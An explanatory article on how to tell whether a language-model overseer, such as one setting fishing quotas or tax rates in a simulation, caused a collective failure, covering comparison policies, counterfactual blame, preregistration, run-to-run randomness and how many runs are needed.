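# Attributing emergent collective outcomes to a single AI agent's decisions

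## The question and its three rival explanations

Some AI systems now make decisions for whole populations. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can set tax rates in a simulated economy, assign work to a group of smaller models, or limit how much each member of a community takes from a shared resource. Sometimes the outcome is bad, as when the resource runs out or a few members end up with nearly everything. Attribution means finding out why, and in particular whether the model in charge was the cause.

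The model rarely chose the bad outcome. It made many smaller decisions, the other agents reacted to them and to one another, and the failure grew out of those reactions. Researchers call such an outcome emergent, meaning that the group produced it without any single member deciding on it. This leaves three rival explanations. The model's decisions may have caused the failure, the surroundings may have been so harsh that it would have happened whoever made the decisions, or it may have been bad luck on that occasion.

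The overseer is the AI agent under evaluation, which has authority over the rules, resources or instructions of others. The population is those others, whether simulated or human. The overseer's policy is how it chooses actions based on what it observes, as distinct from any one action. The environment is everything the test's designers fix in advance: rules, resources, tools, shocks such as bad weather, the make-up of the population and the prompts that give its members their characters. A collective outcome is a measured property of the whole population, such as collapse or inequality.

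### A lake with a model in charge

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 20 agents fish a lake and a language model sets their quotas every month. An evaluator runs the scenario from start to finish 20 times, and the fish stock collapses in 12 runs. The evaluator then replaces the model with a fixed quota and does 20 more runs, and the stock collapses in 4. In each set of 20, half the runs have mild weather and half have drought. The stock counts as collapsed when it falls below 10% of its unfished size. *Addressing the dichotomy of fishing and climate in fishery management with the FishClim model* uses this threshold, though some fisheries researchers use 20%.

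The fixed quota is the comparison policy, which an evaluator puts in the overseer's place to show what would have happened without the overseer's decisions. The stock collapsed in 12 runs under the model and 4 under the fixed quota. The model's decisions alone cannot account for these results, because the 4 collapses under the fixed quota happened without them and the stock survived 8 of the model's runs. Drought cannot account for everything either. Only 10 of the model's runs had drought, so at least two of its 12 collapses came in mild weather.

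Several kinds of test put a model in charge of a simulated population. The closest to the lake is *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which compares groups with no leader, a fixed leader and an elected one. A leader agent writes a harvest policy for a shared resource, and the members decide privately how much to take. What remains multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a ceiling, and the simulation ends if the stock drops below a minimum. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) makes a model the mayor of a city of one million, with weekly control over business restrictions; the citizens are equations, not agents. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model hands out tasks to 12 smaller models and is scored on efficiency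 and equality combined. The best of 20 models scored 30.13, while a simple rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had the fewest tasks scored 36.46. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner model sets tax schedules for up to 100 workers. Other artificial societies have no overseer. The five fishing agents of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) write and vote on their own laws, and Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* varied the model that powers each inhabitant.

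### Why the outcome is hard to trace

Feedback is one obstacle. In a feedback loop, a change in a quantity eventually affects that same quantity, either strengthening or countering the change. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan built a countering loop into the second of their two simulated cities, where people grow more careful as reported cases rise. By their formula, 2,000 cases a day halve transmission before the mayor does anything. Case counts stayed much lower there than in the other city, even under a mayor who mostly reacted late. An evaluator who looked only at case counts would credit the mayor for a reduction caused by the public's caution.

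Delay can also make it hard to attribute an outcome to a single decision. A fish stock is an accumulation, like capital or trust. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* explains that accumulations have inertia because they change only through what flows in and out, so a decision that alters the flow changes the total gradually. A quota that is slightly too high in spring may do no visible harm until autumn. Something similar happens in real fisheries. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* describes a study by Mullon and colleagues of 1,519 records of fish landings, including 366 collapses. One of the three patterns of collapse they found was a sudden drop to zero after years of apparent stability. The last decision before such a collapse is easy to blame, but earlier decisions may have caused it.

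When an outcome depends on a threshold, a small decision can have a large effect. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen by a lake whose fish die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die. The group caused this result, but no fisherman could have changed it alone. An overseer's position is different because one rule applies to every fisherman. If slightly loosening that rule raises the number of overfishers from nine to ten, the change looks small in the record, but all the fish die. Reversing the decision afterwards may not help. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* reports that most of the measures meant to restore collapsed cod stocks in the North Atlantic have worked poorly.

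Finally, a decision can affect the outcome through how other agents respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the reason could be that the treatment was better, or only that the recommendation would have prompted the clinician to step in. On the lake, very strict quotas might drive the agents to cheat, and their cheating would then be part of the policy's effect even though the overseer does no fishing itself.

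*CAMO* (2026) reports that researchers have yet to characterise most of the causal steps from individual behaviour to an emergent outcome in simulations of language-model agents. That is a good reason to compare whole runs before trying to trace the steps within a single run.

### The outcome as a function

Let *Y* be 1 if the stock collapses and 0 if it survives. Then

*Y* = *f*(π, *E*, *U*)

where π is the overseer's policy, *E* is the environment and *U* stands for all the random draws, such as how well the fish breed each month and which words the language models happen to produce. Weather belongs to *E* here, because the evaluator decided which runs would have drought.

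Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, write out such a function step by step. Each new state of the world depends on the previous state, everyone's actions and a random draw. Each action depends on the current state and its own random draw. Once the policies, the rules and all the draws are given, only one course of events is possible. In a simulation, a number called the seed fixes the draws, so two runs with the same seed can have the same random draws for breeding. The seed often does not control the sampling of a language model that runs on a company's servers. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran each of their set-ups ten times with the same seeds and still count the model's own sampling as a source of variation.

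Here *p*(π, *E*) is the probability of collapse across all possible draws, and π₀ is the comparison policy. Under the overseer explanation, *p*(π, *E*) is greater than *p*(π₀, *E*), meaning that the model's policy makes collapse more likely than the fixed quota does in the same environment. The lake's runs give estimates of 12/20 = 0.60 for the model's policy and 4/20 = 0.20 for the quota, a difference of 0.40 averaged over both kinds of weather. Both estimates are rough because each comes from only 20 runs.

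According to the environment explanation, collapse is likely under every policy that could reasonably replace the overseer's. In the herring simulations of *Assessing trade-offs to inform ecosystem-based fisheries management of forage fish*, natural variation led to closures of the fishery even when nobody had caught anything, so no quota could have prevented those closures. The rules of a test can matter as much as natural conditions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had language models trade with fixed private values and costs, and changed only the rules of the market. The traders realised 88.6% of the possible gains when a central mechanism collected sealed offers and matched them, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. An evaluator who saw only the bargaining market could easily have blamed the models for the lower gains.

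The chance explanation is that *f*(π, *E*, *u*) = 1 for this run's draws *u*, but *p*(π, *E*) is low, so the same overseer in the same environment would usually have done fine.

These three explanations can all be true of the same collapse, but an evaluator who finds one may stop looking for the others. Suppose the stock collapsed in a drought run with the model in charge, but would have survived under the fixed quota, or in mild weather, or with one better breeding month. All three explanations are then true. Real fisheries are like this. Researchers have often traced the loss of Atlantic cod to both heavy fishing and unfavourable climate. According to *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries*, overfishing is a major factor, although its effect is often difficult to separate from others.

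The overseer's effect may also change with the environment. Call the effect Δ(*E*) = *p*(π, *E*) − *p*(π₀, *E*). If Δ is larger in drought than in mild weather, policy and weather interact, and the average of 0.40 describes the effect in neither condition. An interaction can even reverse a ranking. In Chupilkin's market with central matching, Gemini realised 100.0% of the possible gains and Claude Sonnet 63.8%. In a market where traders arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers, Gemini fell to 35.2% and Claude Sonnet rose to 81.4%. These models were traders rather than overseers, and each figure rests on ten markets of five periods, so the results don't show how either model would manage a lake. But the reversal does make it hard to defend judging an overseer from a single environment.

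### Three questions that sound alike

"Did the model do it?" can mean at least three things: does the policy raise the risk of such outcomes, did it cause this particular one, or is the model at fault?

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use a lawsuit to separate the question of risk from the question about the particular case. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its drug Lipitor gave them diabetes. They had to establish that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court held that the general claim was not established for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams but could be considered for 80 milligrams. It also held that causation could not be established in the two individual cases selected for closer attention.

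For the lake, the question of risk concerns *p*(π, *E*) − *p*(π₀, *E*), and a fair comparison between sets of runs can answer it. The question about one collapse requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in the same run had something been different. The evaluator has seen *f*(π, *E*, *u*) = 1 and wants to know whether *f*(π₀, *E*, *u*) would have been 0, with the same weather and the same luck. The 12 collapses do not settle this for any one of them, because the stock sometimes collapses under the fixed quota too. Such questions are odd, as Dawid and Musio point out, because everyone already knows that the patient took the drug and fell ill, and only the relation between the two events is uncertain. They argue that judging a single case requires counterfactuals, that studying risk does not, and that some arbitrariness generally remains in the single-case answer even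 with good data.

Fault needs more than causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness for an action *a*, measured against an alternative *a′*, as

δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under *a* than under *a′*, judged before the event, and it is zero if *a′* was no safer. The function *c* gives the cost of each action, and *N*, which must exceed every such cost, sets how much costs count as an excuse. If the action is the choice of a policy, and a well-informed overseer would have expected collapse with probability 0.60 under its own policy and 0.20 under the fixed quota, then δ is 0.40. The degree of blameworthiness relative to the fixed quota is 0.40 if the quota costs no more than the overseer's policy,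 and 0.20 if it costs more by half of *N*.

The probabilities in δ can differ from the ones the agent held. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug after failing to read the warnings about it, and judge the doctor by what he would have known had he read them. An overseer that ignored accurate reports of a shrinking stock would be judged the same way. One that received false reports, and had no reason to doubt them, could cause a collapse with little or no blame. This measure of blame also does not depend on intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. An overseer that sets high quotas to keep the fishing agents fed does not intend the collapse, but its degree of blame is still 0.40.

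## Choosing the outcome and what to compare it with

The claim that an overseer caused a collapse is incomplete until the evaluator names an alternative. On the lake the alternative so far has been a prudent fixed quota, under which the stock collapsed in 4 of 20 runs. Suppose the evaluator does another 20 runs with no quotas at all, again half of them in drought, and the stock collapses in 18. The model's own figure is still 12 out of 20. Its effect on the probability of collapse is then

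0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 compared with the fixed quota

0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 compared with no quotas

So the model made collapse much more likely than it would have been under a prudent quota, but it also prevented a third of the collapses that would have happened with no quotas. More runs would make both numbers more precise, but would not show which comparison to use.

Some formal definitions of causation include the comparison. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the basic claim has the form "*x* rather than *x′* caused φ rather than φ′". In the lake example, this becomes "the model's policy rather than the fixed quota caused collapse rather than survival". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) also measures harm against a default action or policy, and warns that using the same default for every case can give counterintuitive answers. It offers no general method for finding the right default, so the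 evaluator has to choose one and defend it.

### What each comparison measures

| In the overseer's place | On the lake | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | Nobody sets quotas | The effect of having this overseer at all |
| An overseer that does nothing | The opening quota stays in force | The effect of its interventions |
| Random decisions | A random draw sets each month's quota | Whether its choices are better than guesses |
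| A simple fixed rule | The same prudent quota every month | Whether its judgement adds anything to a rule anyone could write down |
| An established formula | A quota calculated from estimates of stock and growth | How it compares with expert methods |
| A competent human | A fisheries manager who reads the same reports | What changes when an AI takes over the job |
| Another model | A second language model with the same instructions | Which of the two models to put in charge |

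The first two rows are easy to confuse. With no overseer, the fishing agents might agree on their own limits or race each other to catch the last fish. With an overseer that does nothing, the opening quota still binds them, and they may still expect someone to enforce it.

An outcome with no overseer is often easy to improve on. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents shared a common resource, and 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse, so almost any quota would look good in comparison.

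A competent human is the obvious comparison if the model would replace a fisheries manager, but few managers have time to play through dozens of simulated fisheries. An evaluator can instead use rules that people have written, such as real tax rates, though fixed rules don't react to events as a person would.

Comparing models only with each other can hide a weakness they share. Shi and colleagues avoided this by also testing four simple rules on their task-allocation benchmark, which has 63 sequences of 50 tasks each. Their score multiplies fairness by efficiency. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by computing cost.

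| Rule for choosing who gets the task | Fairness | Efficiency | Score | Models with a higher score (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 | 0 |
| Among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 | 0 |
| Random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 | 5 |
| One of the six most efficient so far | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 | 20 |

An evaluator would have concluded that every model was a good allocator after testing only the last rule, but that none was after testing only the first. The choice of outcome matters just as much, since all 20 models did better than random allocation on efficiency but worse on fairness.

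The rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks is only a partly fair comparison. The models also saw each recipient's running task count, but Shi and colleagues told them to be fair and efficient without giving them the formula for the score. When the researchers also promised rewards for equal distribution, the best model's score rose by 4.70 points to about 34.7, still below the rule's 36.46.

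### A formula as the comparison: the LLM Economist

Tax policy has an established formula, which the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For income above some high threshold, it gives the best tax rate as

τ = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + α*e*)

*G* is the value society puts on an extra dollar for people above the threshold, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The term α is their average income divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. With *G* = 0.5, α = 2 and *e* = 0.25, the best rate is 50%. If *e* is 0.5, the best rate falls to 33%. The formula therefore requires an estimate of *e*, which in a simulation has to come from how the simulated people behave.

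Karten and colleagues tested the tax-setting planner of their LLM Economist against this formula. A language model plays each of the 100 workers, with a character such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. The workers' skills follow the 2023 US income distribution, and they choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The government returns all the tax revenue in equal shares. The planner revises its rates once per tax year, which lasts 128 simulation steps. The outcome is social welfare, a combined measure of how well off the workers are.

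In the main test, the planner set rates for the seven US federal tax brackets. Compared with the actual federal rates for 2024, social welfare was 93% higher under the planner's rates and 114% higher under the Saez schedule. The planner therefore nearly doubled welfare relative to the federal rates but fell about a tenth short of the Saez schedule. In a second test, with three brackets and purely rational workers, welfare was again higher under the Saez schedule. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10–35% of the Saez optimum across the two tests. In their abstract they describe improving on Saez solutions, but neither of these tests shows an improvement.

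The Saez schedule had a large advantage, however. In the seven-bracket test, Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity, so they tried many variations on the planner's own schedule and kept the one that produced the most welfare. A search that starts from the planner's schedule and keeps only improvements can hardly do worse than the planner. The comparison shows how much room for improvement was left, but it is too demanding a test of whether the planner did harm, because no policy-maker can try dozens of schedules on the same population before choosing one.

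The results also varied with the set-up. Karten and colleagues express welfare as a percentage of the best attainable, and the planner reached 84.9% with the full instructions. It reached 77.9% without the sentence that encouraged it to try new schedules, and 63.0% without the one that told it to stick with what worked. Changing the language model behind the simulation from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o raised the figure from 90.0% to 98.20%. Repeats of the same set-up would also vary, because each run draws new skills for the workers, and a single percentage such as 93% does not show by how much.

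*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model planner with the same two standards and found a different order. The study simulated 50 households over 120 months and scored each tax system by equality multiplied by average wealth. The Saez formula and the US federal rates scored about the same, the language model eventually scored higher than both, and a free market with no taxes scored lowest throughout. The Saez formula set higher rates for lower earners here, so a claim that a planner beat it means little unless the evaluator also reports how the formula was applied and what rates it produced.

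### When the overseer fails to act

Suppose that in one drought run, reports on the fish stock get worse for six months, the model leaves the opening quota unchanged, and the stock collapses. Compared with an overseer that does nothing, the model had no effect, because it did nothing too, so this comparison misses every failure to act. The model's inaction counts as a cause of the collapse only when compared with a policy that would have acted and saved the fish.

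Some such policy nearly always exists, so the evaluator needs a reason to pick one. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. They write this as

*D* = *H* × (1 − *W*)

where *D* is 1 if the flowers die, *H* is 1 if the weather is hot and *W* is 1 if the neighbour waters them. Cooler weather would have saved the flowers, and so would watering, so the equation treats the two alike. It would also treat every other neighbour who could have watered them in the same way.

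Some philosophers deny that omissions are ever causes, some count them as full causes, and others give them a secondary status. A fourth view is that the neighbour's omission is a cause only if she was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all four views with the same equation by adding a ranking of how normal each possible situation is. An alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The neighbour's failure to water the flowers was therefore a cause if she had promised to do it, because watering them was then the normal thing to do, but not if she was out of town and nobody had asked her.

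The fourth view suits overseers best, because their job determines what they should have done. The comparison policy should have the same powers as the overseer. If the rules let the overseer change the quota by at most 10% a month, a policy that closes the fishery overnight is not a fair alternative. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier test of an AI tax planner, did this by giving the planner and the Saez formula the same income brackets. The comparison policy should also see the same information, including any errors and delays. A rule that cuts quotas when the true stock falls below 30% uses information the overseer never had.

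The overseer's duties narrow the choice further. If it was told to protect the stock, the right comparison is a competent policy for doing so, given the same powers and reports. If it was told only to divide a fixed total catch equally, whoever set the total is responsible for the failure to reduce it.

An overseer's usual behaviour should not lower the standard. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who had agreed to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. They suspect that her unreliability makes her no less culpable, although people may assign some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing her. A careless model should likewise face the same comparison as a careful one, and the people who put it in charge may share in causing the result. Whether the model is also at fault depends on what it could have foreseen.

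Evaluators will apply norms like these even if they never write them down. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who later has none left. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. People rated the statement that each had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, though both had done the same thing. An evaluator who expects a model to behave badly could likewise be quicker to treat its quotas as the cause of an outcome, which is a good reason to write down the comparison policy before seeing any results.

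### Fixing the outcome, threshold and horizon

Whether the fish stock collapses is a poor measure of success on the lake by itself, because a quota of zero would score very well while leaving the fishing agents without food. The evaluator also needs to measure the catch and decide in advance how large a reduction in it is acceptable in exchange for a safer stock.

Totals can hide what happens to individual members. In a small version of the LLM Economist, three workers elected the planner. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than they were. How a measure is built can also affect the conclusion. In the seven-bracket test, workers lost half their utility, the model's measure of well-being, if the tax rate in even one bracket clashed with their character's views. Some of the 93% gain over the federal rates may therefore reflect satisfaction with the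 tax system rather than income or free time. An overseer can also do well on one measure and worse on another. Wang and colleagues' planner had the best long-run combination of equality and wealth, but the Saez formula kept inflation lower.

Thresholds need the same care. Suppose that raising the collapse threshold from 10% to 20% increases the model's collapses from 12 to 14 and the fixed quota's from 4 to 10. The difference in collapse rates then shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20, although the runs are the same. Either threshold is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing both results is also choosing how large a difference to report.

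The conclusion can also depend on how long the outcome is measured. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the language model had no clear advantage over the Saez formula or the federal rates in the first 40 months, but it pulled ahead between months 40 and 80 and kept its lead until month 120. Wealth can likewise look fixed over a short period and change over a longer one.

A horizon should be long enough for the population to react. Workers in the LLM Economist took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. With tax years of 8 steps, the planner reached 62.3% of the best attainable welfare, compared with 90.0% when each year lasted 128 steps. On the lake, a run that ends in summer could miss an autumn collapse that the spring quotas had already made likely.

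An evaluator who measures many outcomes and reports the worst will often find harm where there is none. Suppose the overseer has no effect on anything, and the evaluator checks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real measures overlap, which changes the exact figure. Statistical corrections for testing many outcomes work only if the evaluator reports how many there were. The worst result is also likely to be exaggerated, because an outcome is more likely to rank worst when random error makes it look worse.

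The same problem affects every other choice in the design. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The test was run in 2,430 versions, which differed in model, prompt, question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have published a version that showed a human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias.

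Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data. Her template covers the exact model version and prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. It also covers how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, since they could otherwise try many versions and register only the one that worked. Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from running versions until one gives the answer they want. Her argument is stronger for this purpose, since readers of an evaluation cannot see unreported runs.

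A strict plan can still allow for mistakes. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) published its decision rule before the runs it applied to. The rule allowed a pass, a clean negative, or an inconclusive verdict, for which the researchers had to name what prevented a conclusion. They amended the plan three times, once because a model provider rejected their temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. They published each amendment before the runs it applied to, so the results of those runs could not have influenced it.

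For the lake, such a plan could fit on one page. The main outcome is whether the stock falls below 10% of its unfished size at the end of any month before a stated final month, and the second outcome is the total catch. The main comparison is with a prudent fixed quota, which the evaluator sets from the information available at the start, and the secondary comparison is with the runs without quotas. The plan also specifies how many runs each policy gets, how many of them have drought, and how large a difference would count as harm. It should also specify what happens when the model's reply contains no readable quota. If the evaluator drops those runs, the count may miss the model's worst failures, so the evaluator could instead keep the previous month's quota and continue the run.

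## Measuring how much outcomes vary by chance

An evaluator has to decide in advance how many times to run each policy. That number depends on how much the outcome varies when the overseer and the environment stay the same, and in societies of language-model agents it can vary a great deal. *Guardrails Between Agents* ran a simulated town of ten agents five times under identical rules, changing only the seed. The agents committed 123 crimes in one run and 2 in another. An evaluator who saw only one run could have judged the rules a failure or a success, depending on the seed.

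### Where the randomness comes from

Some of the variation comes from the simulated world, such as the monthly random draws that determine how well the lake's fish breed. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), random draws affect the job listings, budgets and task results. A seed fixes these draws because the computer calculates its random numbers from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Two runs with the same seed can still get different draws if one uses up the sequence faster than the other. If a fishing agent leaves the lake in March and the program stops drawing a number for it, the fish may get different numbers from April on. One remedy is to calculate a new seed for every round from the run's seed and the round number. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which studies how opinions converge in groups of language models,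 does this for the models' own random choices.

Those choices happen each time a language model writes a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then draws a random number to pick one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example of how the temperature setting changes the odds among four possible tokens. The most likely token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. On the lake, 20 agents who each choose a catch every month make 240 catch decisions in a year. If each decision had a 1% chance of coming out differently in a repeat run, all 240 would match about 9% of the time.

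The order of turns also affects the outcome. When agents fish one after another, the first finds more fish than the last, and later agents may see what earlier ones took. A simulation can use its random seed to shuffle the order, as *Redundancy Is Not Independence* does. But if the program sends all the agents requests at once and handles the replies as they arrive, the order depends on network speed, which the seed doesn't control.

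The least obvious source of chance variation is the computers that run the model. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

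This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0 instead of 0.1. A company's servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the sums. Traffic from other customers therefore changes the model's probabilities very slightly, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost tied. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), answers can differ even when the server handles each request alone, because it sometimes reuses calculations from earlier requests.

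Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers with modified software, although in a separate speed test an improved version of that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer cut the output of its whole group of requests by 56%, and suggests that this slowdown may be why developers mostly keep such methods for debugging and verification. Evaluators who use a hosted model usually have to accept the variation and measure it.

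Technical failures add more variation. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents compete or cooperate to survive, about three errors occurred per run, and the simulation substituted a fallback action. Hosted models and their software also change over time. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. An evaluator who did all the model's runs one week and all the fixed-quota runs the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the overseer. Alternating runs of the two policies avoids this.

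### How small differences grow

Most of these differences start out tiny, and many disappear. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that disturbances the size of a rounding error either grow exponentially or die out within the early layers of a language model. Hydari and Iqbal describe two loops that can enlarge a difference once it has changed a token. In the first, each new token depends on the ones before it, so one different word can change the rest of the answer. In the second, the agent acts on the changed answer, sees a different result and makes its next decision in a different situation.

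A population adds another feedback loop, because the agents also respond to one another. A fishing agent that announces a catch of six tonnes instead of five may prompt others to raise theirs, and when the stock is near a threshold, a few tonnes can determine whether it recovers. An overseer that cuts quotas promptly whenever the stock falls may instead offset early bad luck. The overseer's policy therefore partly determines how much outcomes vary between runs, so this variation is worth reporting alongside the collapse rate.

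The best-known evidence that interaction makes outcomes unpredictable comes from an experiment on people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes MusicLab, a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see only the names of the bands and songs, and others to also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. They divided this second group into eight "worlds", which had the same songs but separate download counts, all starting at zero.

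The same songs fared differently from world to world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who chose independently. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They ran the experiment twice, first showing the songs in a randomly ordered grid and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The list, which was a stronger signal of popularity, made success more unequal and harder to predict.

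Each world had different participants, so the worlds would have varied somewhat even without any influence. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group into two halves, 1,000 times, and measured how much the songs' shares differed between the halves. The shares differed more between worlds than between halves. Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent to the process and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it.

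Even someone who knows the policy π and the lake environment *E* perfectly may be able to give only a probability of collapse, because the outcome also depends on the draws *U*. The song experiment suggests why a good overseer can have a bad run, but people choosing songs are only loosely comparable to models sharing a fishery, and the experiment cannot show how large the effect is on the lake. Participants within one world seem to agree about which songs are good, so the hits look predictable afterwards. An evaluator who reads the log of a single collapse may likewise find a convincing explanation in it, even if most repeats of that run would have ended well.

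### Counting runs, not agents or decisions

The lake's 20 fishing agents share one stock of fish, so when it collapses they all lose their catch. Their results in a single run are therefore not 20 independent pieces of evidence about the overseer. Monthly decisions are not independent either, since each depends on the state left by the previous ones.

Treating agents in the same run as independent can make weak evidence look like proof. Suppose each run has 20 agents, and the stock collapses in 3 of 5 runs under the model and in 1 of 5 under the fixed quota, ruining every agent in those runs. Then 60 of 100 agents are ruined under the model and 20 of 100 under the quota. A standard test on those counts would give a probability of less than one in a million that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. If we count runs instead, the probability is about one half. Ecologists call this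 mistake pseudoreplication. To avoid it, *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* first reduces each run or market to a single figure and then calculates the uncertainty across those figures.

Averages over runs can also mislead by hiding how often the stock collapses. Suppose that under the model, the stock ends at 5% of its unfished size in each of the 12 runs that collapse and at 60% in each of the 8 that survive. The average is then 27%, although no run ends near that level. Another overseer that kept the stock at exactly 27% in every run would have the same average and no collapses.

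The simulated town has a similar problem. The researchers compared two ways of proving reported crimes, with five runs each. The runs had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes when a digital record supplied the proof, and 21, 68, 46, 67 and 65 when reports succeeded only some of the time. The averages, 52 and 53, suggest no difference, but the medians, 33 and 65, suggest that the record halved crime. With so much spread, five runs each are too few to tell whether the record made a difference.

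When outcomes fall into distinct types, counting the runs that end in each type is more informative. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of how moral behaviour evolves, used 20 replicate runs, 8 of them in its baseline setting. For each setting, it reports how many runs ended with each moral type still alive and counts extinctions separately. For the lake, the evaluator can report how many runs collapsed and, separately, the size of the stock and the catch in the runs that did not.

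### How many runs are enough

Fisher's exact test can compare two policies by counting the runs that collapse. It takes the total number of collapses as given and calculates the *p*-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the policies do not differ. With 3 collapses in 5 runs under one policy and 1 in 5 under the other, there are 210 ways to choose which 4 of the 10 runs collapsed. In 110 of them, the split is 3 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction. The *p*-value is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52, which is well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

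The lake's actual result has the same collapse rates but four times as many runs. For 12 of 20 against 4 of 20, *p* is about 0.02, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. An approximate 95% interval shows how large the effect might be:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) = 0.40 ± 0.28

The model may have raised the risk of collapse by anywhere from 12 to 68 percentage points. The formula treats all 20 runs as interchangeable, although the evaluator assigned drought to half of them and mild weather to the other half. If drought makes collapse more likely, the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

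Before starting, the evaluator can turn the calculation around and ask how many runs a given difference would need. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. For collapse rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *m*, the number of runs per policy is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

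| Collapse rate under the overseer | Collapse rate under the comparison policy | Runs needed per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | about 23 |
| 60% | 30% | about 42 |
| 60% | 40% | about 97 |
| 60% | 50% | about 390 |

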